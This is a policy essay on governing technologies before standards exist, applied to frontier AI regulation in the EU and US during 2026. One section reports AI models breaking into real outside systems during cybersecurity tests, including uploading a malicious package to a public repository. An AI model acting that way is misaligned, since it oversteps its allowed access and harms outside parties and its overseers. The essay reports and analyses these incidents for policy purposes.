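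David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the other classic argument in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a government could easily control a technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow," as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. One reason, according to the UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that people with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it. The device makers that benefited from the FDA's delay fit this description, as do the Chinese savers who stood to lose their money if regulators closed the platforms.

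Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to prefer choices whose mistakes they could correct, and to favor many small units over a few very large ones. He did not conclude that governments should forbid new technologies until they understand them. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite his dilemma and ignore his remedies. California's permits for driverless cars come fairly close to his approach. Officials there took Waymo off the freeways in six days, long after its cars had become part of daily life, because they had kept the power to do so.

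### The precautionary principle

Many environmental treaties and declarations contain some version of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration has a mild version, which says governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity, which amounts to forbidding the activity by default.

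Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all." Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Forbidding a drug protects patients from its side effects but exposes them to the disease, so a rule against creating risks would forbid the ban as well as the drug. The principle seems to give guidance, he argues, because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they tend to think nature is benign.

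This is a strong argument against using the principle as a general rule, but it doesn't show that a particular ban is wrong. Someone who weighs the risks on both sides can still find that the ban does less harm. Sunstein himself says it "makes sense to expend resources to prevent a small chance of disaster." In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a Technology Liberation Front blog post about faults the two camps share, Thierer also admits that precaution comes in milder forms.

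Lawyers have since extended the debate to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle in international law to the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence. It considers whether the principle requires governments to regulate or only justifies them if they do, which matters for choosing a default. Under the Rio wording, a government could respond with reporting duties and testing while leaving the technology in use.

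### How the default changes the length of the gap

So far the arguments treat the length of the gap as given, but the default also affects how hard people push to end it.

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner explained the mechanism in a 1989 article about contracts. When a contract doesn't cover some point, a court applies a default rule, usually the one that most parties would have chosen. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a "penalty default", a rule that one side dislikes, so that this side will reveal what it knows. In an English case of 1854, a mill had to stay shut because a carrier was late with its broken crankshaft. The court held that a carrier does not owe lost profits unless it knew they were at stake. This rule gives customers with a lot to lose a reason to say so in advance.

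The developer of an unregulated technology usually knows the most about it. Under a ban, the developer loses money every month that the agency lacks the information to write a standard, so it presses for rules, as the drone companies did. If the technology is permitted by default, patients, pedestrians or savers bear the risks of delay. Few of them press for a rule, and the developer has little reason to volunteer what it knows.

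Penalty defaults have limits in this setting. Firms that are shut out want permission, not necessarily a good standard, so they will usually press for a light one. Exemptions can also weaken the pressure for a standard by satisfying the best-organized firms first. Legislators must also be willing to tolerate the penalty. The EU postponed its medical device deadlines when doctors warned of shortages, because the ban would have hurt patients as well as manufacturers.

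Governments can create some of the same pressure without a ban by giving permission an expiry date. British lenders could keep trading, but any lender that did not apply by a set date lost its permission. This penalised the firms that had the information, while their customers could still borrow.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how these considerations fit together. The numbers are hypothetical and could represent millions of dollars. The model compares permitting and forbidding with an ideal world that has standards from the first day.

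- **Forbidding** for Td months costs Td × b, where b is the monthly benefit that the public goes without.
- **Permitting** for Tp months costs Tp × (h + pL). The public enjoys the benefit but suffers h, the ordinary monthly harm that standards would have prevented. Each month also brings a chance p of a disaster that costs L.

Suppose a ban forgoes benefits of b = 10 a month, while permission causes ordinary harm of h = 4 a month and carries a monthly chance p of a disaster with a loss of L = 2,000. Suppose also that the agency takes 18 months to write the standards under a ban and 36 months under permission, because fewer people press it to finish. The loss from forbidding is then 18 × 10 = 180. The loss from permitting is 36 × 4 = 144 if there is no chance of a disaster. The two are equal when 36 × (4 + 2,000p) = 180, which gives p = 0.05 percent a month, or about a 1.8 percent chance of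 a disaster over the three years.

Permission is better below that figure and prohibition above it. The break-even point moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Cost of forbidding | Cost of permitting, without disasters | Break-even chance of disaster per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 144 | 0.05% |
| Both gaps last 18 months | 180 | 72 | 0.3% |
| The ban lasts 48 months | 480 | 144 | 0.47% |
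| Permission lasts 45 months | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| A disaster costs ten times as much | 180 | 144 | 0.005% |

Permission would be the better choice even at a risk six times higher if it did not lengthen the gap before standards are written. If that gap lasts at least two and a half times as long under permission as under a ban, ordinary harm alone makes permission the worse choice.

The disaster term matters most when people disagree about a technology's dangers. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company using the AI Futures Project's judgment that 18 months of development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI. That averages more than 7 percent a month, roughly 150 times the break-even figure here. Anyone who accepts that judgment should favor a ban, or at least a much slower pace, under almost any values for the other terms,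 while someone who thinks the chance is close to zero should favor permitting development.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out learning. In reality, use can reveal that the harm is smaller or larger than expected, and so can research during a ban. Gan's scenario shows how much depends on the research. Even with all its computing power on safety work, the company would need at least 17 months to bring its final model's risk below the proposed monthly limit. In one version of the plan, a period of safety research followed by development at the normal pace cuts the risk of catastrophe to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. If safety research is much less productive than assumed, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the one-year limit on delay.

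A second omission is partial standards, such as a private body's voluntary test, which could reduce harm before the official rule arrives. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) favor voluntary standards for AI as a "second-best" solution that adapts faster than government rules, though they accept that these standards are not binding and that industry may capture the bodies that write them. They also warn against rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. Having standards from day one is such an ideal, so the useful number is the difference between 180 and 144.

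Finally, the model assumes that people obey the ban and that the technology does not move abroad. Both assumptions make a ban look more effective than it would be.

### How the model compares with the earlier cases

The main assumption, that permission lasts longer than a ban, fits the earlier cases fairly well. China let lending platforms operate for nine years before it had binding rules, and old high-risk devices stayed on sale for 43 years while the FDA dealt with them. The crowdfunding ban lasted four years, and small commercial drones got their rule four and a half years after Congress asked for it. Both the bans and the periods of permission were longer than in the example. With a four-year ban and nine years of permission, the break-even chance of disaster falls to about 0.02 percent a month.

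But a ban does not guarantee that standards will come quickly. Drone companies have waited ten years for a general rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight. The cases also differ in difficulty, and nobody yet knows how to write the standard that has taken longest for driverless cars.

The assumption that a ban loses the full benefit of a technology looks too strong. Hobbyists kept flying drones, some companies flew them without permission, and Amazon tested its own overseas. Start-ups raised money from accredited investors or took advance orders. This activity preserved some of the benefit, but it also meant that the bans prevented less harm than in the model.

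The benefit of permitting a technology can also include safety. Waymo's low injury rate counts as a benefit because a ban would have kept human drivers on those trips. A regulator that counts only the harm the new technology does will underestimate the harm of a ban.

A constant monthly chance of disaster is a suitable assumption for an explosion or a plane crash, but not for metal-on-metal hips, which harmed patients one by one, or the Chinese platforms, whose debts to savers grew as long as new money came in. In those cases L rises with every month of permission, so the total harm grows faster than the length of the gap. This is Collingridge's dilemma in the model's terms, and it is a reason to act early on products whose harm builds up unnoticed.

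### Exemptions, caps and other middle courses

Governments rarely choose either extreme. Most of the cases included at least one of five measures in between:

| Measure | What it does in the model | Where governments used it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | Recover some of the lost benefit | Film crews' drones, Zoox | Use up the agency's staff time |
| Caps | Limit how large a disaster can get | Exempt cars, crowdfunding | May not change with the evidence |
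| Temporary permission | Sets a date for the gap to end | British lenders, EU crypto firms | Customers may take it for approval |
| Reporting duties | Show how much ordinary harm there is | Driverless cars | Say little about rare disasters |
| Insurance | Pays victims and puts a price on risk | California's driverless tests | Insurers avoid the largest losses |

Exemptions suit a technology with few users, each of whom can explain their plans. They work worse as demand grows, as the FAA's experience with drones showed.

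Caps have the most developed theory behind them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which requires expanding the technology, from learning by waiting. In its model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator and cares less about harm to others. The regulator gets the best worst-case outcome by limiting how fast the technology can grow, adjusting the limit as evidence arrives, and letting the company go slower if it chooses. Among policies that achieve this outcome, this is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) recommends a fixed tax on development up to a hard quota, which the regulator can also adjust as it learns. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) likewise finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually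 if it can learn about the dangers over time.

In the simple model above, a cap has no such advantage, because allowing a tenth of normal use gives a weighted average of the two defaults, which is never better than the better of them. A cap helps if people learn something from limited use, or if limited use shortens the gap or keeps a disaster disproportionately small. Regulators have not always adjusted caps to fit the evidence. The SEC quintupled the crowdfunding limit after five years, but the limit of 2,500 exempt cars a year is the same as it was before the House voted to raise it in 2017. Caps on numbers also work only where harm grows with numbers. They limit the harm from cars because each car can hit only the people near it, but they do little about a product if one copy is enough to cause the whole disaster.

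Temporary permission worked best where the authority had said in advance what it would eventually require. In June 2020 the FDA told makers of Covid-19 vaccines that a vaccine should be at least 50 percent effective. Pfizer applied for emergency authorization that November, with results from a trial of about 44,000 people, and received it three weeks later. It received full approval in August 2021. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper that updates the 1973 study, found that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits." The FDA had set the standard before anybody had a product to submit, and it already knew how to judge a vaccine trial, whereas regulators of driving software had neither a standard set in advance nor an established way to judge the product.

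Reporting duties cost little and are compatible with either default. They can provide a good measure of ordinary harm if companies also report how much they use the technology, which NHTSA does not require for driverless cars. They provide much less information about the risk of disasters. In the illustrative example, 36 months without a disaster would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the monthly chance was below about 8 percent. Showing that it was below the break-even figure of 0.05 percent would take about 500 years without a disaster. Reports of near misses are therefore more informative than a clean record, but the federal crash order does not cover them.

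Insurance makes a company pay for some of the risk it creates, and an insurer has its own reasons to inspect what it covers. California requires companies that test driverless cars to carry $5 million of coverage or an equivalent guarantee. Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian its car dragged between $8 million and $12 million, so the minimum would not have covered that one injury. Cruise could pay because General Motors owned it. Liability can also discourage useful work. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent when it seemed that product liability in that field might expand.

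Private insurance doesn't fully cover the largest risks. When Congress wanted companies to build nuclear power plants in the 1950s, insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money and capped total liability at the sum of the two. Companies then built the plants, and the public carried the risk of damages above the cap.

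## What interim arrangements govern frontier AI today?

Governments are using several of these middle courses for frontier AI at once. The European Union imposes duties on companies that make the models but has postponed its rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. The US federal government reviews some models before release under a framework it has not published. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety plans and incident reports. None of these governments makes developers wait for a technical standard before releasing a model.

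### Why the European standards were late

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the law defines by their use. These are systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and AI safety components in products EU law already regulates, such as toys and medical devices. A frontier model comes under these rules only when a company builds it into such a system.

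Legislators wrote the duties in the EU AI Act in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure for any use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC to supply the detail. Without a harmonised standard, a company has to make its own case to the authorities that it complies, which is harder and more expensive.

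CEN and CENELEC planned to finish the standards by August 2025, a year before most high-risk duties were due to begin, but the work slipped into 2026. According to the newsletter adamleonsmith, which follows AI standards, resources were tight and the committee was so large and diverse that it was slow to agree. The Commission had also asked for standards in areas with no established practice, whereas the American officials who wrote the first car standards in 144 days had existing specifications to copy.

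European standards have been late before. The revision of the main cement standard has been under way for more than a decade, and the industry has had to look for other routes to market. Cement makers could keep using the old version, so the delay mainly hurt those with new kinds of cement. Radio equipment is a closer comparison to AI. The EU adopted cybersecurity duties for it before any harmonised standard covered them, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan on paying a notified body instead of assessing their own products. The standards arrived in 2025, after the EU had postponed the duties by a year.

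The AI Act contains the same mechanism for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Makers may assess their own systems if they have applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment.

### From a conditional start to fixed dates

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the standards:

1. The Commission would confirm that standards or other compliance tools were available.
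2. The duties would begin six months later for uses such as hiring, and 12 months later for AI in regulated products.
3. If no confirmation came, they would begin anyway, on December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively.

The US stablecoin law has much the same design.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes disagreement within industry over the start date. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the date tied to the standards. Telecommunications associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asked for fixed dates. Nongovernmental organizations disputed that the timetable needed to change. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it did not do a separate impact assessment because it considered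 the amendments "technical in nature."

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) dropped the link between the start dates for AI duties and the standards, and kept only the two latest dates. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties for uses such as hiring would have begun. It postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties for AI in regulated products by 12 months.

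Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the new law is meant to make sure companies have the standards before the requirements start. The law doesn't guarantee this, because its preamble tells the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time" but nothing happens if the Commission fails to do so.

The conditional version would have let the Commission control the starting date and left companies unsure of it until six or 12 months beforehand. Fixed dates make planning easier, but finishing the standards early would not bring earlier protection, and if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in the autumn of 2027. The EU has now postponed its dates for both medical devices and AI, so a company could reasonably expect another extension and put off the work.

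The postponement also increases the number of systems that will be exempt from the new requirements. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the starting date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Companies now have 16 more months to put hiring or credit systems on the market under this exemption. The exemption should shrink faster than the American one for old medical devices, because companies redesign software often and a competitor cannot claim the exemption by showing that its product resembles an older one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

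One part of the same law needed no standards: a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, less than five months after adoption. Legislators could move quickly because they were forbidding a result rather than specifying how well a system must perform. Providers of general image generators still have to judge whether their safeguards are "reasonable and adequate."

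### What applies to general-purpose models in Europe

The AI Act reaches frontier models more directly through its rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and the law firm Cooley notes that the postponement did not affect them. Every provider must document its model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

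No harmonised standard exists for these duties. Until one does, the Act lets companies use a code of practice to show compliance. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office led the drafting and published the code on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began.

The code was quicker to write than the standards, partly because its drafters did not need a committee's consensus and partly because it leaves more to the companies. Under its safety chapter, each company writes its own framework setting out the risks it will look for and the level of risk it considers unacceptable. An inspector can check whether the company follows its framework, but there is no common test that every model must pass.

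The code also gives companies less legal protection than a standard would. The 2026 amendments note that it creates no presumption of conformity, so the AI Office can count a company's adherence in its favor and still find a breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The duties still bind Meta and xAI, but they have to show compliance another way for the chapters they didn't sign.

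The AI Office could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This is the frontier AI arrangement most like Britain's treatment of lenders in 2014, since companies keep operating while the duties apply to them. Unlike the lenders, AI developers do not have to pass a review by a set date to stay in business.

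### The June order and the first gate

At the start of 2026, the US government reviewed new AI models only through voluntary testing agreements between the Commerce Department and some developers. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. A draft executive order in May would have given the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before release, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order that President Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

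Besides giving early access, a developer may ask whether its model is covered and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model before the public. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that developers keep control over when they release a model. According to Just Security, a law and policy publication, the president could not lawfully have created a binding permit system without authority from Congress, and the order cites none.

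Others thought the order had more substance than the disclaimer suggests. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government test for dangerous capability. The order's test is classified, though, so only officials and the developers they brief can use it.

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and its public version, Fable. Export-control law concerns foreigners' access to technology, and the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the result as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. In practice, Americans lost access too. By November Anthropic was again offering a Fable model to the public.

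On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company objected that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later, on July 8.

Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported from CNBC's sources that by mid-July Anthropic and OpenAI also needed the government's approval for the lists of companies allowed to use their cybersecurity models. The two companies had previously drawn up those lists themselves.

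For almost two months, officials made these decisions under a framework whose criteria were unfinished and unpublished.

### The framework that nobody published

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline and were talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that staff went through the draft on August 4 with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies.

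Most of what outsiders know comes from people at those meetings who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave these details:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk."
- Open models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it.
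- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single agency is in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release rather than early ones.

The exemption for open models is hard to defend on safety grounds alone, because it excludes from review the models that nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. A company can switch off a closed model or change its filters after release. The exemption makes more sense if open models are less capable than the best closed ones by the time they are released, because they would then give attackers little that they did not already have. It also avoids a rule that foreign developers could ignore.

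### Is it a licensing system?

The White House says participation is voluntary. Formally, OpenAI agreed to a request and nobody ordered it to delay. But the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reads the June export controls as an implicit threat to companies that refuse, and thinks OpenAI understood it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, similarly called the arrangement involuntary on the day GPT-5.6 appeared.

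The agreement between the two think tanks is stronger evidence than the number of articles using the phrase "de facto licensing." Adam Conner wrote both the liberal think tank's article and the October list of open questions on the website Lawfare, so they are not independent.

The critics' case is weakest on why the Commerce Department imposed the export controls. If it acted because Fable was dangerous, the episode is little evidence of what happens to a company that declines a review. But if it acted to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Defense Department in court, then no developer can safely refuse. Conner himself accepts that the controls may have been legitimate. Published criteria would help outsiders judge the motive, because they could check whether the government treated Fable as it would have treated any model with the same abilities.

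Even so, the GPT-5.6 release suggests that the system is not purely voluntary. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but held it back at the government's request and said publicly that it disliked the arrangement. It would probably have refused if it had felt free to. In practice, the government had some control over the timing of at least one major release.

### The September accord and its deadlines

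On September 29, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft attended the August meeting but did not sign.

In the accord, the companies promised "robust internal controls," an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding," so no court can enforce it. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the text adds that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

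The accord had no dates until December 3, when company leaders and the government's AI task force agreed on some. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the first report of the meeting. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists what each company has to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
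| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These are the first fixed dates in the federal arrangements that apply to companies rather than officials, and outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies meet them. But the accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish. The standards are also internal, so six companies may write six different ones, and an auditor would check each company against its own. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. An early auditor could help a company write better standards, but it would then be judging its own advice.

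It is unclear who in the government could judge the results. The Commerce Department's center for AI testing and standards, now known as CAISSI, is supposed to be independent. In November its staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If that continues, the officials with the technical knowledge will answer to the people who negotiated the accord.

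### California, New York and Illinois

State laws are the only binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, and all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's law has applied since January 1, 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

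New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois later passed a law with the same elements. Because developers sell the same models nationwide, a framework published in one state is available to readers in all of them. The shorter reporting deadline may matter more, since a company that must report to New York within three days gains little by delaying its report to California.

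The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, supports this approach because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The approach suits an interim period because the state can require a company to explain what it is doing before knowing what a safe model looks like. The published frameworks also give officials material for writing standards later. NHTSA rejected a similar idea for self-driving cars in 2020 because it could not judge the answers.

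The law is limited because each company largely sets its own standards. A company could be penalized for breaking a cautious framework but not for following a lax one, which gives companies some reason to promise less. California also cannot suspend a model the way its DMV suspended Cruise's permits. The state laws may not last, because a presidential order issued in December 2025 seeks to counter state regulation of AI.

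### Which kinds of gap these are

Most of these arrangements permit frontier AI while standards are pending. They differ in what they require of companies in the meantime and in whether anything forces the interim period to end.

| Arrangement | Kind of gap | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Permission while standards are pending | Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 |
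| EU rules for general-purpose models | Permission, with general duties already in force | A harmonised standard, with no date set |
| Export controls of June 2026 | Prohibition for foreigners unless officials allow access | A decision by officials |
| White House framework | A gate with unpublished criteria | Nothing fixed |
| September accord | Permission, with voluntary promises | Nothing fixed, though the promises have dates |
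| State laws | Permission, with duties to publish and report | No standards planned |

No arrangement resembles the crowdfunding ban. The White House framework is the hardest to classify because it is formally voluntary, like the accord, but companies have held back a release and changed their partner lists at the government's request. Outsiders also cannot find out what would satisfy the officials, so the framework belongs in its own row.

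The table also shows that the pressure to finish is weakest in the American federal system, where nobody has promised a standard by any date. Companies that have read the framework can accept it, and those that have not read it are the least able to demand a change.

### Who loses when the criteria are unpublished

The government has a good reason to keep part of its test secret. If it published exactly which hacking tasks trigger a review, attackers would learn what the government fears most, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. This justifies keeping the test questions secret, and perhaps the threshold, but not the definition of a covered model, the steps of the review, or how officials choose trusted partners.

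Keeping the framework secret most obviously hurts smaller developers. A company that expects to reach the frontier next year has to plan its launch, funding and customer contracts without knowing whether it will face a 30-day review, while its larger competitors have seen the draft. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' worry that the government may be deciding who gets a head start. According to Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

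That claim is plausible but easy to overstate. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework, so some of them currently lose only certainty. Officials also delay big developers' launches, a burden that small developers escape.

Would-be users also lose out, because a rural hospital, local utility or foreign government that wants to be on the list has no published way to apply. The order calls for trusted partners so that operators of critical infrastructure can use a powerful model to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers get the model. A secret list is also open to favoritism. Conner gives the example of an administration giving one political party's committee a new model before an election but not the other's. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had, because the criteria are secret.

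Finally, the public loses the chance to correct mistakes. In an ordinary rulemaking, commenters would probably have questioned the exemption for open models and the missing definitions. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors one of the bills before Congress, said AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned."

### What went wrong in the meantime

The clearest incidents of the period happened during safety work. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers could have downloaded it.

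In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behavior in four cases misaligned, meaning that they acted against what their developers intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. UK government testers reported a separate incident. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models entered another company's systems during a test. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

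Three developers had similar accidents within a few months, which suggests a shared weakness in how companies set up these tests. A standard for the tests would not be especially hard to write. It could require testers to confirm that a model has no route to the internet before they ask it to attack anything, and an inspector could check that without understanding how the model works.

The federal arrangements did not cover this problem. The June order concerns the government's access to a model before release and sets no conditions for a company's own tests. The accord came three weeks after Anthropic's last disclosure. The accord's internal controls may eventually extend to testing, but each company will decide whether they do.

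California's reporting duty would probably not have covered the break-ins either. Under its definition, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can also count, but Anthropic found no concealment. Like NHTSA's crash-reporting order, the duty leaves out near misses.

The public therefore knows about the break-ins largely because companies disclosed or confirmed them. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering assessment of its own models, and a rule that punished every disclosure could discourage the next one. But outsiders cannot tell how many similar incidents other developers have not disclosed. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting, the power to investigate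 serious incidents, and more visibility into how companies use their models internally.

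## In what order should rules for frontier AI be made?

Legislators who want binding rules for frontier AI mostly draw on the same tools: expert staff, incident reports, emergency powers, licenses and technical standards. They disagree about which should come first, and any order leaves a gap until the later tools are in place. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three detailed bills, each introducing the tools in a different order.

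### The SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up tests for advanced models and the government could block a dangerous one. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, much as federal examiners do in the largest banks, and would test models before a company released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet standards written by the government. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders, such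 as a company whose systems a model broke into during a test.

The SAFE draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing center limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much the company puts into developing them. That is close to the adjustable speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. On the first day, a developer could carry on as before unless it received such an order.

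The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, starts from the opposite default and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organizations would do the testing. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's bill would in effect formalize what the White House already does, which would at least give the arrangement the congressional authority it now lacks.

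Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. She introduced the first version on July 23 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, who has not formally joined the revised bill. The text of that first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out a sequence:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, an Under Secretary of Commerce issues rules on what a company's safety framework must contain and on how private verifiers get a license.
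2. After a year, large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do. A large developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and taken in more than $50 million.
3. Licensed verifiers judge whether the safeguards of the very largest developers are adequate. These have spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion over the same period.

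The July text defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can check this by measurement, as an engineer can check a stopping distance. Each prospective verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, so two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

The deadline for publishing a framework is counted from enactment, so late rules would not postpone it. Delay would affect the verifiers more, because they could not get licenses until the Under Secretary had written the licensing rules.

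| Bill | What a developer may do on the first day | Who sets the requirements | What late standards would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE draft | Release models, unless it receives a halt order | The government | Evaluators would have no agreed pass mark, but officials could still halt a model |
| MONITOR | Release a model only with approval, once licensing begins | A Commerce Department regulator | Officials would rely on their own judgment, or developers would wait |
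| FRONTIER | Release models, unless the government blocks one | Companies, within federal minimum requirements for their frameworks | Frameworks would still be due under the July text, but verifiers could not start |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them once Democrats take control. If the new Congress passed the SAFE draft in mid-2027, most of its duties would begin around the end of 2028.

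### Overriding state laws

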